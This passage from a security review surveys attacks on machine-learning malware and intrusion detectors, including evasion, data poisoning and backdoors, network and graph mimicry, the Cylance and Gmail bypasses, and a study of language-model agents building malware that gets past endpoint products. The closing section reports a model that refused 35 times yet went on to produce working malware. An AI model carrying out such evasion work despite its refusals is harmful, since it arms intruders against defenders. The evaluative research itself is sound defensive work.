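| AT-MaxMA | 23.3% | 65.2% | 96.6% | 9.6% |
| PAD-SMA | 36.3% | 89.8% | 94.6% | 10.4% |

The four defences that only added a second model failed after four feature changes to a typical app, the same number as with no defence. Adversarial training helped against small attacks, and AT-MaxMA was the most effective defence at both 10 and 50 changes. None of the defences worked when the number of changes was unlimited.

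The "no limit" column seems closer to the real problem, because attackers have little reason to keep their additions to an Android app small. A limit of 10 or 50 would matter more if every change risked breaking the malware.

PAD-SMA is the clearest case of a defence that looked strong until it was tested against an adaptive attack. In earlier tests, 15 attacks had success rates below 16.55%, even with no limit on changes. The σ-binary attack succeeded 3.32% of the time when it ignored PAD-SMA's second model, but 94.56% of the time when Jafari and Shameli-Sendi designed it to get past both models.

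The second models can also set suspicious apps aside for further analysis instead of declaring them malicious. In this mode, PAD-SMA set aside 4.56% of apps when there was no attack. At that rate, a service that checks 10,000 apps a day would leave about 456 for a person or another system to judge.

The evaluation is limited by the age of its apps, which date from 2011 to 2018. The attack also changed features without producing working apps, so the percentages are upper estimates of what a real attacker could do with the same features. The test was still fair to the defences, because their designers had claimed robustness in feature space and the defences failed there.

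### Whether robustness carries over to a different attack

Li and colleagues tested whether training a detector against one good attack teaches it to recognise altered malware in general. They used a detector that its owners retrain regularly to cope with concept drift.

The detector, AdvDA, turns each Windows program into an image and classifies it with a neural network. Every month, the researchers retrained the network on older malware from March to May 2024 plus 500 newly labelled files, both malicious and harmless. They also trained it to represent old and new files similarly, so that what it had learned from the old ones would still apply. After each retraining, they tested it on the following month's malware, for a total of five tests.

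The experiments used two very different attacks. The first is a white-box gradient attack that slightly changes the brightness of pixels across the image. It was run with two limits on how much any pixel could change, 2/255 and 8/255 of the full range. The second, MalGuise, changes the program itself by rerouting its control flow without changing what it does. The only information MalGuise uses about the detector is its score.

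For each attack, the researchers trained defences on altered versions of either the new files alone or both the old and new files. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded, averaged over the five months and three false positive rates between 0.5% and 2%. The researchers trained the pixel defences in the table on the small changes.

| Altered files used in training | Small pixel changes | Larger pixel changes | Rewritten programs | Malware caught without attack |
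|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% |
| Pixel changes, new files | 28.6% | 99.9% | 15.0% | 68.4% |
| Pixel changes, old and new files | 3.2% | 75.9% | 13.8% | 66.6% |
| Rewritten programs, new files | 100% | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% |
| Rewritten programs, old and new files | 100% | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% |

The best of these pixel defences works very well, but only against changes of the size used in training. The attack always succeeded against the undefended detector. Training on altered new files cut the attack's success rate to 28.6%, and including the old files cut it to 3.2%. When the attacker could change each pixel by four times as much, the rate rose to 75.9%. Training on the larger changes reduced this to 12.1%, but the detector then caught only 57.5% of malware when nobody was attacking.

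The defences did not help against the attack they had not been trained on. Detectors trained on rewritten programs failed every time under the pixel attack, as the undefended detector did. Detectors trained on pixel changes did about as badly against rewritten programs as AdvDA did with no defence. Small differences between 10% and 15% in that column mean little, because the results varied by about as much from month to month.

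For anyone assessing a claim that a detector is robust, the most important result is Li and colleagues' conclusion that robustness depends on both the detector and the threat. In their table, attack success against the same model is 3.2%, 75.9% or 13.8%, depending on the attacker. A buyer can't infer much about the next attack from a robustness figure reported without the attack used, its size and the attacker's knowledge.

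The failure under the rewriting attack is more worrying, because that attack produced actual program files. The pixel attack altered images, and changing almost every pixel would mean changing almost every part of the program. Li and colleagues did not show that any working program matches those images. A defender who had to choose would therefore have good reason to train against the rewriting attack. Doing so with only the new files barely reduced detection and raised training time from about 15 minutes to 45 minutes a month. Adding rewritten versions of the old files took over 18 hours and left the detector catching only 31.3% of malware.

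Even the undefended figure of 12.9% is specific to one attack and one classifier. Li and colleagues ran the same rewriting attack on MalConv, a classifier that reads raw bytes, and it succeeded more than 90% of the time. They think AdvDA's image network happens to be insensitive to small local changes.

McFadden and colleagues got a more encouraging result when they hardened seven Android detectors over 15 rounds with their own learned attack. Afterwards, that attack succeeded only 9.9% of the time, even when the attacker had full knowledge of the detectors. The robustness also carried over to a simpler attack that was not used in the hardening, which always picks the code fragment that lowers the detector's score most. It succeeded 16.3% of the time. Robustness carried over poorly in the other direction. When detectors were hardened with the simpler attack, the learned attack still succeeded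 62.4% of the time. The simpler attack repeatedly used the same few fragments, while the learned one had tried many combinations during training.

Both attacks, though, chose from the same list of code fragments. The researchers then trained the detectors with only half the list and gave the attacker the rest in stages. The learned attack's success rate rose from 8.7% with half the list to 91.3% with the full list.

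The two studies suggest that adversarial training can protect against a new way of searching among familiar changes, if the training attack was varied enough, but protects poorly against changes that were missing from training. In the formula, a better search can find a higher maximum over Δ(z), but it cannot find a version that the defender left out of Δ(z). Real attackers write their own tools and have no reason to limit themselves to published changes.

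Hardening also lowered the detectors' average F1 from 80.4% to 74.8% in the first month of testing, and the protection needs upkeep. When McFadden and colleagues updated hardened detectors each month with ordinary files only, the success rate of a fixed attack rose from 0.1% to 19.4%. Adding freshly attacked files to each update kept it at 0.6%. Bostani (2025), in *Rethinking the Security of Machine Learning in Malware Detection*, adds that the benefit of adversarial training depends jointly on the features, the realism of the attacked examples and the flexibility of the model, so a method that works for one detector may work less well for another.

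### Poisoning: the same files with the wrong labels

Adversarial training works only if someone labels the altered files correctly. Košťál and Jureček showed what happens when the labels are wrong.

Researchers used several attack programs to produce two collections of altered Windows malware, one of 44,347 files sorted by family and one of 33,596 sorted by type. Of the originals that a widely used 2018 classifier had caught, 98.4% in the first collection and 92.2% in the second had an altered version that it missed. That classifier was an easy target, since it had caught only 42.1% of the originals in the first collection. A 2025 successor caught 97.6% of those originals and was hard for all the attack programs to evade. Most leading antivirus products also resisted the altered files fairly well.

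Košťál and Jureček's poisoning experiment is based on a hypothetical vendor that collects new files and labels them with an existing detector. Some altered malware evades the detector and enters the training data labelled as harmless, so the attacker doesn't need access to the vendor's systems. The researchers varied how many altered files entered the training data and what share of them were mislabelled, and trained 99 classifiers on each version of the data.

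On the collection sorted by family, a classifier with clean training data missed 26.1% of altered malware. The researchers then trained a new classifier on data in which 0.5% of the files were altered and falsely labelled, and it missed 92.8%. Both classifiers had an F1 of 0.996 on the ordinary test files. The new one had learned from the poisoned files to treat marks left by the attack programs as signs of harmless software, and the ordinary test files had no such marks. A vendor that checked only overall accuracy would not have noticed the problem. It would have needed a separate test set of altered malware with labels it could trust.

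With correct labels, the same altered files made the classifier harder to evade, as adversarial training is meant to do. On the first collection, they generally still helped when 10% of them were mislabelled, but did harm at 20% or more. On the more varied second collection, they still helped at 20%.

The exact figures warrant some caution. The classifier trained on the first collection had learned to recognise a narrow set of malware families very well but little else, and it caught only 27.5% of malware in the second collection. The same attack programs also produced both the poisoned files and the altered test files, which probably made it easier for the classifier to apply the false association it had learned. Košťál and Jureček did not check that the altered files still ran. None of this affects the finding that a tiny share of false labels can do serious damage while the usual accuracy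 score stays the same.

Attackers can also alter harmless programs so that a classifier flags them as malware. In *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* (2025), the most effective methods succeeded with 84% to 97% of files. An attacker could use such files to cause false alarms, or to fill a training set with harmless software labelled as malicious.

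Poisoning attacks can work even when every training file is labelled correctly. In a clean-label attack, the attacker plants a chosen pattern in harmless files. The detector learns to treat the pattern as a sign that a file is harmless, and then lets through malware that carries it. Researchers call this a backdoor. Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors*, altered harmless files amounting to 1% of the training data. With the best patterns, the detector missed about 99% of the malware that a model trained on unaltered data had caught, while its accuracy on ordinary files stayed near 98%.

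That success rate depended on planting the pattern in harmless files that already resembled malware. With randomly chosen files, the same patterns worked only about 15% of the time on the newer of two datasets. A standard filter for unusual training examples also found nearly all the files carrying the strongest patterns, so a defender who ran it could have removed them before training. On the older dataset, however, a less conspicuous pattern still let through 86.9% of malware, and the filter found none of the files carrying it. Utomo and colleagues designed the patterns using the original training data, which a real attacker would have to guess at or approximate. They also changed only the values of features they considered realistic to alter, and did not build programs that carry the patterns.

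## Laboratory attacks on network and behaviour detectors

Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson argued in 2010 that machine learning is poorly suited to finding new attacks in network traffic. A learned model recognises things that resemble its training examples, but defenders most want to catch attacks unlike any they have recorded. Ordinary traffic also varies widely between networks and from hour to hour, so much of what looks unusual is harmless. Sommer and Paxson also urged researchers to consider how real attackers would evade a detector. Researchers have since run many evasion tests, but often by editing the numbers computed from recorded traffic rather than by sending packets.

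### What the detector computes and what the attacker controls

Most of the detectors in these experiments ignore the contents of traffic, which encryption often hides. Instead, they group packets into flows. A flow is the traffic between two programs over one connection, identified by the two network addresses, the two port numbers and the protocol. For each flow, the detector computes features such as duration, the number of packets and bytes in each direction, packet sizes and the time between packets.

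Some detectors divide time into short windows and compute features separately for each. In *Out of Sync, Out of Sight*, Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Kabachi (2026) used two-second windows and only five features: the number of packets, total bytes, the time the packets spanned, and the average and spread of the gaps between packets.

An attacker at one end of a connection controls only some of these numbers. Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, counted 42 of 82 flow features as under the attacker's control. Those 42 describe what the attacker's computer sends and when, along with totals that depend on it. Zaro treated the other 40 as fixed, including the size and number of the victim's replies and the flags set by the two computers' networking software.

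Researchers disagree about which packets to assume an attacker can change. *A Novel and Practical Universal Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lets the attacker change the packets coming back as well. That is reasonable for malware that reports to the attacker's own server, because the attacker controls both ends, but much less reasonable for someone scanning another organisation's computers.

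### Altered records that describe impossible traffic

Suppose a flow has ten packets spread over nine seconds, so the nine gaps between them average one second. An attack program that edits the features directly might find that an average gap of half a second lowers the detector's score, and change only that number. No real traffic could have both that average and the recorded duration, because nine gaps of half a second add up to 4.5 seconds, not nine. A real attacker would have to send the packets faster, which would also change the duration and might raise the score again.

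In *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks*, Grini, Taheri and colleagues (2025) measured how often such edits produce invalid records. They ran seven standard attack methods on a neural network and checked the altered records for contradictions, such as a service that doesn't exist under the stated protocol. For the worst method, 80.3% of the records were invalid. Keeping only the valid records reduced the measured severity of most of the attacks by 52% to 99.8%.

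These percentages come from NSL-KDD, a revised version of a benchmark from 1999, and would probably differ on newer data. The published filter checks only protocols, services, flags and yes-or-no features. It would accept the impossible flow in the example above, so even the lower severity may be an overestimate.

Ennaji and colleagues checked whether the numbers in each window were arithmetically consistent, and found that direct edits made them inconsistent in roughly 44% to 67% of windows. Their check was imperfect, because it sometimes rejected a similar share of windows when they had changed only the timing of recorded packets and recalculated every feature.

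Working with whole packets avoids these contradictions but doesn't guarantee that the attack still does its job. *PLAA* (2026) describes a method that evades detection by making packets larger. This raised the traffic rate, which conflicted with the purpose of one of the attacks, which is meant to send traffic slowly.

### Defences tested on altered records

*Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Network Intrusion Detection* (Nasir, Javed and colleagues, 2026) tested a defence called LARAR on UNSW-NB15, a dataset from 2015. LARAR is a form of adversarial training that puts extra effort into the neural network layers that altered inputs disturb most. The table shows the accuracy of three detectors. The first two attacks use full knowledge of the detector, and the third uses records that fooled a different model.

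| Detector | No attack | Gradient attack, one step | Gradient attack, ten steps | Records that fooled another model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 94.2% | 12.5% | 8.9% | 15.3% |
| Adversarial training | 94.9% | 27.0% | 28.7% | 38.3% |
| LARAR | 95.0% | 31.5% | 33.2% | 42.5% |

LARAR did better than ordinary adversarial training, but it was right only a third of the time, which is worse than a coin toss. The attacks were standard ones, so an adaptive attack designed to get around LARAR's additions might do more damage.

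The drop to 8.9% is also weak evidence about real traffic. Nasir and colleagues limited the size of each change, but they describe no rule to ensure that real traffic could produce the altered records, and they generated no traffic. Accuracy is measured on harmless flows as well as malicious ones, and it could hardly have fallen so far unless the attack had also altered the harmless flows, which an intruder does not control. The study's figures for the number of features and the division of the data are also inconsistent.

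*AMDS* (Olukola and Rahimi, 2026) did include an adaptive attack. Its defence runs six classifiers and looks for signs of tampering, such as disagreement between the classifiers or unusual feature values. On the CSE-CIC-IDS2018 dataset, recorded in 2018, the defence averaged 84.8% accuracy across seven attacks, compared with 80.9% for the six classifiers alone. Most of the gain came from one attack that added random noise to the features. Against gradient-based attacks, the defence did slightly worse than the undefended classifiers, and its accuracy on unaltered traffic fell from 98.3% to 96.3%.

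Under the stronger of two adaptive attacks, AMDS was 94.4% accurate, while the undefended classifiers scored 95.8%. A much cruder attack, which shifted every feature by a small fixed amount, cut AMDS's accuracy to 55.2%. The adaptive attack was evidently weak, so surviving it is poor evidence of robustness. Olukola and Rahimi had set the tampering alarm to flag 10% of unaltered records, but it flagged only 3.1% of the records in this attack. On UNSW-NB15, the defence did not improve accuracy. This study also edited features rather than sending traffic.

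Zaro's results show how much the limits on an attacker matter. The attacks could change only the 42 features under the attacker's control, and a typical feature could at most roughly double. The attacks were adaptive, since some used the detector's own gradients or scores, but they produced no network traffic. Four detectors that had caught at least 99.9% of known attacks still caught between 90.9% and 99.7% of the altered versions. Detectors based on decision trees did best, and an exact search for evasions confirmed their results.

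### Attacks that change the packets

Ennaji and colleagues designed an attack that exploits the time windows used to compute the detector's features. A packet sent slightly earlier or later can fall into the neighbouring window, which changes the features of both. The attacker never interacts with the detector or learns its verdicts, so the attack isn't adaptive. The researchers changed the timestamps of recorded packets and recomputed the features, but did not send the packets over a network.

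With shifts of up to one second, the results depended almost entirely on the type of malicious traffic. In one collection of industrial traffic, three detectors missed 85% to 96% of the windows they had previously flagged in one kind of denial-of-service attack. In another collection, the rate for denial-of-service attacks was below 2%. The vulnerable traffic came from slow attacks that hold many connections open with few packets, so moving one packet could completely change or empty a window. Part of the measured success came from empty windows, which produce no record to classify.

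Larger timing shifts were also easier to notice. Ennaji and colleagues ran four timing monitors on one type of attack traffic. Together, the monitors missed 83.6% of it when the maximum shift was a tenth of a second, but 34.0% when the maximum was a full second. Monitoring for odd timing can therefore limit this attack. Small shifts usually get past the monitors, but they also do less to hide the traffic.

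*A Hard-Label Black-Box Evasion Attack against ML-based Malicious Traffic Detection Systems* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence from real packets. Its attack, NetMasquerade, learns the packet sizes and timing of ordinary internet traffic, then makes malicious flows resemble it by changing delays and adding packets that do nothing. The attack adapts to the detector, using reinforcement learning to revise its changes according to whether the traffic is blocked. It made at most ten changes to each flow.

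Liu, Zhao and colleagues sent the resulting packets through a testbed with six published detectors and 12 kinds of malicious traffic, including scans, floods and botnet communications. On average, 96.65% of malicious flows got through. That figure includes any flows the detectors would have missed without the attack, but these were probably a modest share, since random changes to the timing let through only 11% to 22% on average, depending on the detector. The attack left the malicious payloads unchanged, and the sending rate stayed almost the same in the two floods where it was tested.

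The researchers also tested two of the detectors with BARS, a form of randomized smoothing in feature space. The attack's success rate stayed high on all eight sets of traffic. Adding even a few packets can change many features at once and move the flow outside the distance within which BARS's guarantee holds.

NetMasquerade works only if the attacker can tell what the detector decided. The experiment assumed a detector that sits in the path of the traffic and drops whatever it classifies as malicious, so a reply shows that a trial flow got through. A sensor that only copies traffic and raises alerts gives no such sign. The attacker must also send many trial flows before the attack works well. Against one detector, it reached 35.6% of its eventual success rate after 200 trial flows and 88.9% after 1,000. Liu, Zhao and colleagues argue that this is too little traffic to set off common scanning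 alarms, but a defender has at least some chance of noticing it.

This success is hard to reconcile with Zaro's high detection rates. One of the six detectors computed features similar to Zaro's, and NetMasquerade still evaded it 96% of the time. The studies used different traffic and different models, and NetMasquerade was limited in how many packets it could change but not in how far the features could move. Testing both attacks on the same detectors would show which difference matters.

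### What the benchmarks do to the results

Many of these studies depend on a few public datasets, whose flaws affect measurements of robustness as well as ordinary accuracy. Researchers generated much of the traffic years ago in small test networks. *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025) lists errors that users have found in the popular Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity (CIC) datasets, which include CIC-IDS2017 and CSE-CIC-IDS2018. The errors include duplicated packets, packets grouped into the wrong flows, inconsistent timestamps and wrong labels.

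*Deep Learning for Contextualized NetFlow-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) adds that these two datasets separate attacks and harmless traffic in time in an unrealistic way. If an attack always happens on a Tuesday afternoon, a model can score well by learning the time. Network addresses offer a similar shortcut when the same few computers launch all the attacks. Zaro removed addresses, ports and timestamps for this reason, and discarded about 385,000 of 2.1 million flows because they were duplicates or appeared under more than one label.

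The way researchers divide the data can also inflate test results. One attack can produce thousands of nearly identical flows, and a random split puts some in the training data and others in the test data, so the detector mostly has to recognise flows it has practically seen before. Campos (2026), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, reproduced earlier studies with near-perfect results. Performance was often lower when all the flows from each attack campaign were kept on the same side of the split. Models trained on one dataset also did poorly on others, even closely related ones.

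Zaro's experiments show the effect on robustness directly by comparing a random split with one that trains on the earliest 70% of each kind of traffic and tests on the rest. The table shows the detection rate for unaltered attacks, for the most successful alterations, and for whole families of attack left out of the training data. XGBoost, like a random forest, is a collection of decision trees. The thresholds were set for a false positive rate of 1%, but the actual rate rose to about 1.5% on later traffic.

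| Detector | Split | Known attacks | Altered attacks | New families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | Random | 100.0% | 99.8% | 76.2% |
| Random forest | By time | 99.5% | 98.5% | 69.6% |
| XGBoost | Random | 100.0% | 99.8% | 40.2% |
| XGBoost | By time | 99.8% | 98.2% | 37.2% |
| Neural network | Random | 99.9% | 90.9% | 25.8% |
| Neural network | By time | 96.2% | 80.3% | 18.2% |

The neural network's detection rate for altered attacks fell by more than ten points when the data was split by time instead of at random. This would be expected if a random split leaves close relatives of each test flow in the training data, because a slightly altered flow still resembles them. Testing robustness on a benchmark with this leakage can therefore make a defence look better than it is, while allowing impossible edits makes it look worse. There is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel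 out.

The last column supports Sommer and Paxson's argument. XGBoost caught nearly every altered version of a familiar attack but only two in five flows from unfamiliar families. An intruder facing that detector would do better to switch to a different kind of attack than to disguise the old one. Zaro originally planned to use altered attacks as a substitute for new ones, but changed the study's subject when the two gave such different results. The gap between the two detection rates appeared again on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, where it ranged from 16 to 68 percentage points.

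### Mimicry on a computer

Researchers often represent the activity that EDR products record on a computer as a provenance graph. Its points are processes, files and network connections, and its links are actions such as opening a file or starting another program. If a document opens a script that downloads a program, the graph connects the document, script and program, even if each event looks ordinary on its own. A detector trained on graphs of normal activity flags parts of a new graph that don't fit.

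In a mimicry attack, the attacker keeps the malicious steps but surrounds them with actions that harmless programs commonly perform, so that the process looks normal to the detector. Suppose a simple detector scores a process by the share of its actions that are unusual. A process with 5 unusual actions out of 20 scores 25%. If it also performs 480 ordinary actions, the score drops to 1%, although the 5 unusual actions do the same damage. Real graph detectors use more complicated summaries of a process and its neighbours, but added ordinary actions can dilute them in much the same way.

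David Wagner and Paolo Soto published a paper on mimicry attacks against host-based detectors in 2002, and Goyal, Han and colleagues applied the idea to provenance graphs in 2023. *ProvAgent* (2026) reports that earlier work had found several well-known graph detectors highly vulnerable to mimicry. *SoK: Timestamps Are Not a Time Model* (2026), a review of intrusion detection on individual computers, describes a study in which mimicry evaded every graph-based detector tested without changing the effect of the attack.

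Later detectors have done better against mimicry:

- *MirGuard* (2025) trains its detector on deliberately altered graphs. Under graph manipulation, its AUC fell by less than 10%.
- *Beyond Nodes vs. Edges* (2026) combines several views of the same activity. The researchers added between 1,000 and 5,000 camouflage links, which lowered the detector's scores modestly but did not hide the malicious behaviour.
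- *ProvAgent* learns what each kind of program normally does, so ordinary actions by the wrong program can add to suspicion. Its performance stayed stable under the 2023 attack.

These results show that the published attack does not work well against some graph detectors. They are weaker evidence about a new attacker, because Goyal and colleagues designed the attack before either detector existed. The *ProvAgent* test used their released code, and *Beyond Nodes vs. Edges* reproduced the same attack. Someone adapting it to *ProvAgent* would choose camouflage that suits the program being imitated, which the test did not cover. The Android defence PAD-SMA failed against an attack adapted to it.

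Monotone scoring would stop simple dilution, but a busy, harmless program might eventually collect enough suspicious actions to cause a false alarm.

Mimicry also differs from tampering with the log. The *SoK* review points out that the records can remain accurate while the detector misses the attack in them. An investigator who later has a reason to look can still find the malicious steps, whereas if the attacker deletes or backdates records, the investigator may have to reconstruct events from other sources.

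### Legitimate administration tools

An intruder can also look normal by using software already on the computer. Operating systems include tools that administrators use every day to run scripts, manage remote computers and copy files. An intruder who has stolen an administrator's password can use the same tools without bringing in malware, so a file scanner has nothing to examine. The individual actions may be identical to legitimate ones, but the context gives the intruder away, such as when an accountant's computer suddenly starts managing a server at night.

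Misusing a legitimate tool poses a different problem from disguising a malicious file. A detector can learn that a certain tool rarely runs on a certain computer, but rare maintenance jobs look the same as misuse, and the information that would distinguish them may be in a work schedule that the detector can't read. CrowdStrike's sample policy only raises alerts for this kind of misuse.

Hand-written rules do not easily solve the problem. The *SoK* review cites an analysis of public detection rules written in Sigma, a common format for sharing such rules. The analysis found that small changes to commands or process details evade many of the rules. Broader rules would be harder to evade, but they would also match more of what administrators do, giving analysts more alerts to judge.

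## Tests of deployed products under attack

Getting past a deployed product is harder than fooling a classifier in a laboratory. The attacker has to defeat every layer that examines the file, usually without knowing how those layers work, and the altered file still has to run as intended on a real computer. Tests of deployed products are more relevant to customers than laboratory tests, but their results depend heavily on what the testers count as a success.

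### The Cylance bypass of 2019

Cylance claimed in its marketing that the machine learning in its antivirus product, PROTECT, could predict attacks months or even years ahead. In July 2019, the Australian security firm Skylight Cyber announced that PROTECT's neural network was strongly biased towards one video game. When Skylight added pieces of text from the game's main program to known malware, PROTECT usually classified the malware as harmless.

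SC Media traced the bias to Cylance's staff, who had whitelisted some of the game's files, perhaps because the product kept raising false alarms about them. *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), an advisory from the CERT Coordination Center, mentions some unusual design choices Cylance made to build in whitelisting, but describes the model's heavy reliance on a few details as an example of a common weakness in machine learning. An exemption meant for one game in effect made any file containing the game's text look safer. The worked example above had the same weakness, because harmless features had a negative weight and anyone could add them. A monotone detector would not have had this flaw, but Cylance would then have needed another way to stop flagging the game.

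Skylight's post, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, reports that the method worked on all ten of the leading malware programs of May 2019 and on close to 90% of a larger set of 384. In Cylance's own tests, the success rate was 50%. The CERT Coordination Center considered the difference unimportant because an attacker would need little effort either way. The method didn't involve rewriting the malware, so even an unskilled attacker could use it on any program they had.

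Cylance learned of the flaw on the day Skylight published it and sent customers an automatic patch three days later. The patch checked for tampering with the features, limited cases where a few features dominated the score, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. In *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'*, Loeb (2019) criticised Skylight for giving Cylance no warning but accepted that the finding was real.

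The CERT Coordination Center expected the patch to stop the published version of the attack and make similar ones harder to find, but not to solve the problem, because the remaining features almost certainly left attackers enough to work with. It also thought Skylight's way of finding such features would probably work on other vendors' products, and it advised developers to keep signatures and hand-written rules alongside machine learning. According to Loeb, Skylight had similarly thought that the whitelist became a serious flaw only because PROTECT had no second method to check the network's conclusion.

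### Gmail: fooling the model that chooses the scanner

A second method doesn't help if the file never reaches it. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, a study by Google and Google DeepMind researchers, shows how this can happen in Gmail.

Gmail checks attachments in three stages, because running the most advanced scanners on every file would be too slow and expensive:

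1. A fast scan looks for signatures of known malware.
2. If that finds nothing, one or more routers identify the type of file.
3. The file goes to a scanner that specialises in that type, such as PDF documents or Windows programs.

One of the routers is a neural network called Magika. Google reports that Magika improved the F1 score for file-type identification by 12% over Google's earlier rules, and that 11% more files reached specialised document scanners as a result. Adding the model therefore improved protection against ordinary malware. It also gave attackers a new target, because a malicious PDF that Magika mistakes for something else may go to a scanner that isn't designed to find malware in PDFs.

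Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of a file, taken from the beginning, middle and end. Google had published the model as open source, and Gmail was using the same version. An outsider could therefore carry out a white-box attack on a production system, working out on their own computer which bytes to change.

The researchers first ignored whether the altered files would still open. Across 1,130 files of 113 types, changing five bytes was enough to fool Magika 90% of the time. They then tested seven common formats, including PDF, Word and JavaScript, and changed only parts of a file that don't affect how it works. A 90% success rate then required changing 13 bytes. With no limit on the number of bytes, the attack always worked.

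These percentages measure how often Magika misidentified the file type, not how often malware reached an inbox. For the whole pipeline, the study describes one proof of concept, which used a malicious PDF. The researchers chose a file that popular antivirus scanners did not detect, so that the signature check would not stop it. They also had to remove the ".pdf" extension, because Gmail appeared to send any file with that extension straight to the PDF scanner, regardless of Magika's output. Gmail then delivered the file to a second account that the researchers controlled.

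The missing extension makes the attack less practical. The file still opened normally on one version of Linux, but on other systems the attacker might have to persuade the victim to put the extension back. The experiment shows that an error by the router can lead to the file being delivered, but not how often this would happen.

### Keeping part of the model secret

The researchers looked for a defence that would make Magika harder to attack than other parts of the pipeline. They tried retraining the model and keeping the new version private. An attacker who then used one substitute model and changed ten bytes succeeded only 35% of the time. But attackers can train several substitutes and search for changes that fool all of them, and such changes usually fooled the private model too. Having the private model read slightly different parts of the file failed for the same reason. With enough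 substitutes, the success rate rose above 90%.

As with malware classifiers, adversarial training did not make Magika robust to attacks outside the training. It worked up to the number of changed bytes used in training, but attacks that changed more bytes succeeded almost every time. Training against ten-byte changes also lowered Magika's accuracy on unaltered files from 99% to 97%, and training against 15-byte changes lowered it to below 90%. At Gmail's scale, even the smaller drop would affect a very large number of attachments.

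The defence that worked best scrambles a file's bytes with a secret key before Magika reads them, using one round of a standard encryption method that normally takes ten or more. One round leaves enough of a pattern for the model to learn file types, but an attacker without the key can't reproduce the model's input. The researchers gave the attacker 512 substitute models, each trained with a different key. Even with 50 changed bytes, the attack succeeded only 20% of the time. Scrambling takes less than a microsecond per file, and Google has deployed the defence in Gmail.

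Scrambling explains only part of the drop in the attacker's success rate from 90% at 13 bytes to 20% at 50 bytes, because the attacker had an exact copy of the model in the first case but not in the second. A fairer comparison is with the other private models, which an attacker with many substitute models could fool more than 90% of the time.

The researchers acknowledge that the number of bytes changed is also a poor measure of effort, because attackers can usually change more bytes if they need to. The defence can still fail if someone obtains the key, sends a very large number of test files to Gmail, or changes a great many bytes, even at random. It mainly removes the advantage that attackers gained from the open-source release.

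### AI agents against six endpoint products

Skylight and the Gmail researchers were specialists who each studied one product closely. *BypassGym* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could get past endpoint products without expert guidance. An agent is a language model that can use tools, check the results and try again. The study used five lightweight models: DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, Qwen3.7 Plus, GPT-6 Luna and GLM-5.3 Flash.

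The researchers gave each agent a payload, the part of the malware that does the attacker's work, and a library of publicly known evasion methods. They used three payloads, all from publicly available toolkits, that let someone control a computer remotely. The agent had to build a Windows program that would run the payload on a computer protected by one of six products.

Each program first had to work on a computer with no security product. It then went to the protected computer, where it had to keep running for about 80 seconds, contact the researchers' server, carry out a command and transfer a file in each direction. If a program failed, the agent could see which checks it had failed and revise the program, for up to ten rounds.

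The researchers ran each of the 90 combinations of model, product and payload once, and the agents succeeded in 71 (79%). DeepSeek's model did best, with 17 successes in 18 runs, and Qwen's did worst, with 10. The table also shows how the products handled the toolkits' standard, unaltered programs, and how many of the successful programs still worked one to four weeks later.

| Product | Unmodified programs stopped | Agents' successes | Still worked weeks later |
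|---|---|---|---|
| Windows Defender | 3 of 3 | 15 of 15 | 14 of 15 |
| Trend Micro | 1 of 3 | 14 of 15 | 14 of 14 |
| Kaspersky | 3 of 3 | 13 of 15 | 8 of 13 |
| Elastic | 3 of 3 | 13 of 15 | 10 of 13 |
| Sophos | 3 of 3 | 11 of 15 | 11 of 11 |
| Bitdefender | 2 of 3 | 5 of 15 | 5 of 5 |
| Total | 15 of 18 | 71 of 90 | 62 of 71 |

With only 15 runs per product, the difference between 13 and 15 successes means little. The gap between Bitdefender and the other products is harder to attribute to chance.

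*Mutate to Bypass* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, August 2026), a study by an overlapping team, reports bypassing all seven commercial products tested, with peak success rates of 90% against Windows Defender and 86.7% against Trend Micro.

### How much the 79% means

The most important qualification is that the researchers counted a run as a success even if the product raised an alert about the program, as long as it let the program run. They ignored alerts partly because the products don't report them all consistently, and they also argue that a real attacker may not care about alerts if the commands work. That is true if nobody responds, but in an organisation with a SOC, the outcome would also depend on who reads the alerts about programs that weren't blocked, and how quickly. The 79% is the share of runs that produced a working program the product failed to block, and nobody knows how many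 of those 71 runs raised an alert.

Some of the successes are also weak evidence of evasion, because in three of the 18 pairs of product and payload, the product had already let the toolkit's standard program through. Excluding those pairs leaves 61 successes in 75 runs, or 81%, so they did not inflate the overall result. But they do affect the results for individual products. Trend Micro stopped only one of the three standard programs, and 9 of the agents' 14 successes against it came from the other two payloads.

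Bitdefender let one toolkit's standard program through, but only one of the five agents managed to deliver that toolkit's payload. Three used up all ten rounds without success, and the other refused the task. Those three agents' additions may have looked more suspicious than the original program. Excluding runs with this toolkit, the agents succeeded against Bitdefender in 4 of 10 runs.

The test also began with the malicious program already on the computer, where the researchers' software launched it. A real intruder would first have to get the program there, perhaps by email or from a website, which would give other defences a chance to stop it. SE Labs' *Security Evaluation Test Report Enterprise Endpoint Security* (2026) warns that tests starting this late prevent many products from using all their protection. The test also left out the later stages of an attack, when intruders usually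 steal passwords or reach other computers. A product that missed the first program might block those steps.

Other features of the experiment probably made the attackers look weaker than they could be. Yuan and colleagues used lightweight models and a limited library of methods, and they regard their success rates as lower bounds. They retested the 71 successful programs after giving each product a day to download updates, and 62 still worked. Of the nine that failed, five stopped running and four kept running but never contacted the server. Only Kaspersky stopped a large share of the programs that had got past it, although vendors often describe cloud updates as a way to catch up quickly with new malware.

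The agents' models refused to do the work in only four runs, and their refusals did not reliably prevent it. In one of those runs, the model refused 35 times and later produced a working program.

### Revision mattered less than a new program

The agents succeeded in 71 of the 90 runs. In 58 of these, or 64% of all runs, the first program that the agent tried against the product got through, so most successes did not depend on learning from the product's response.

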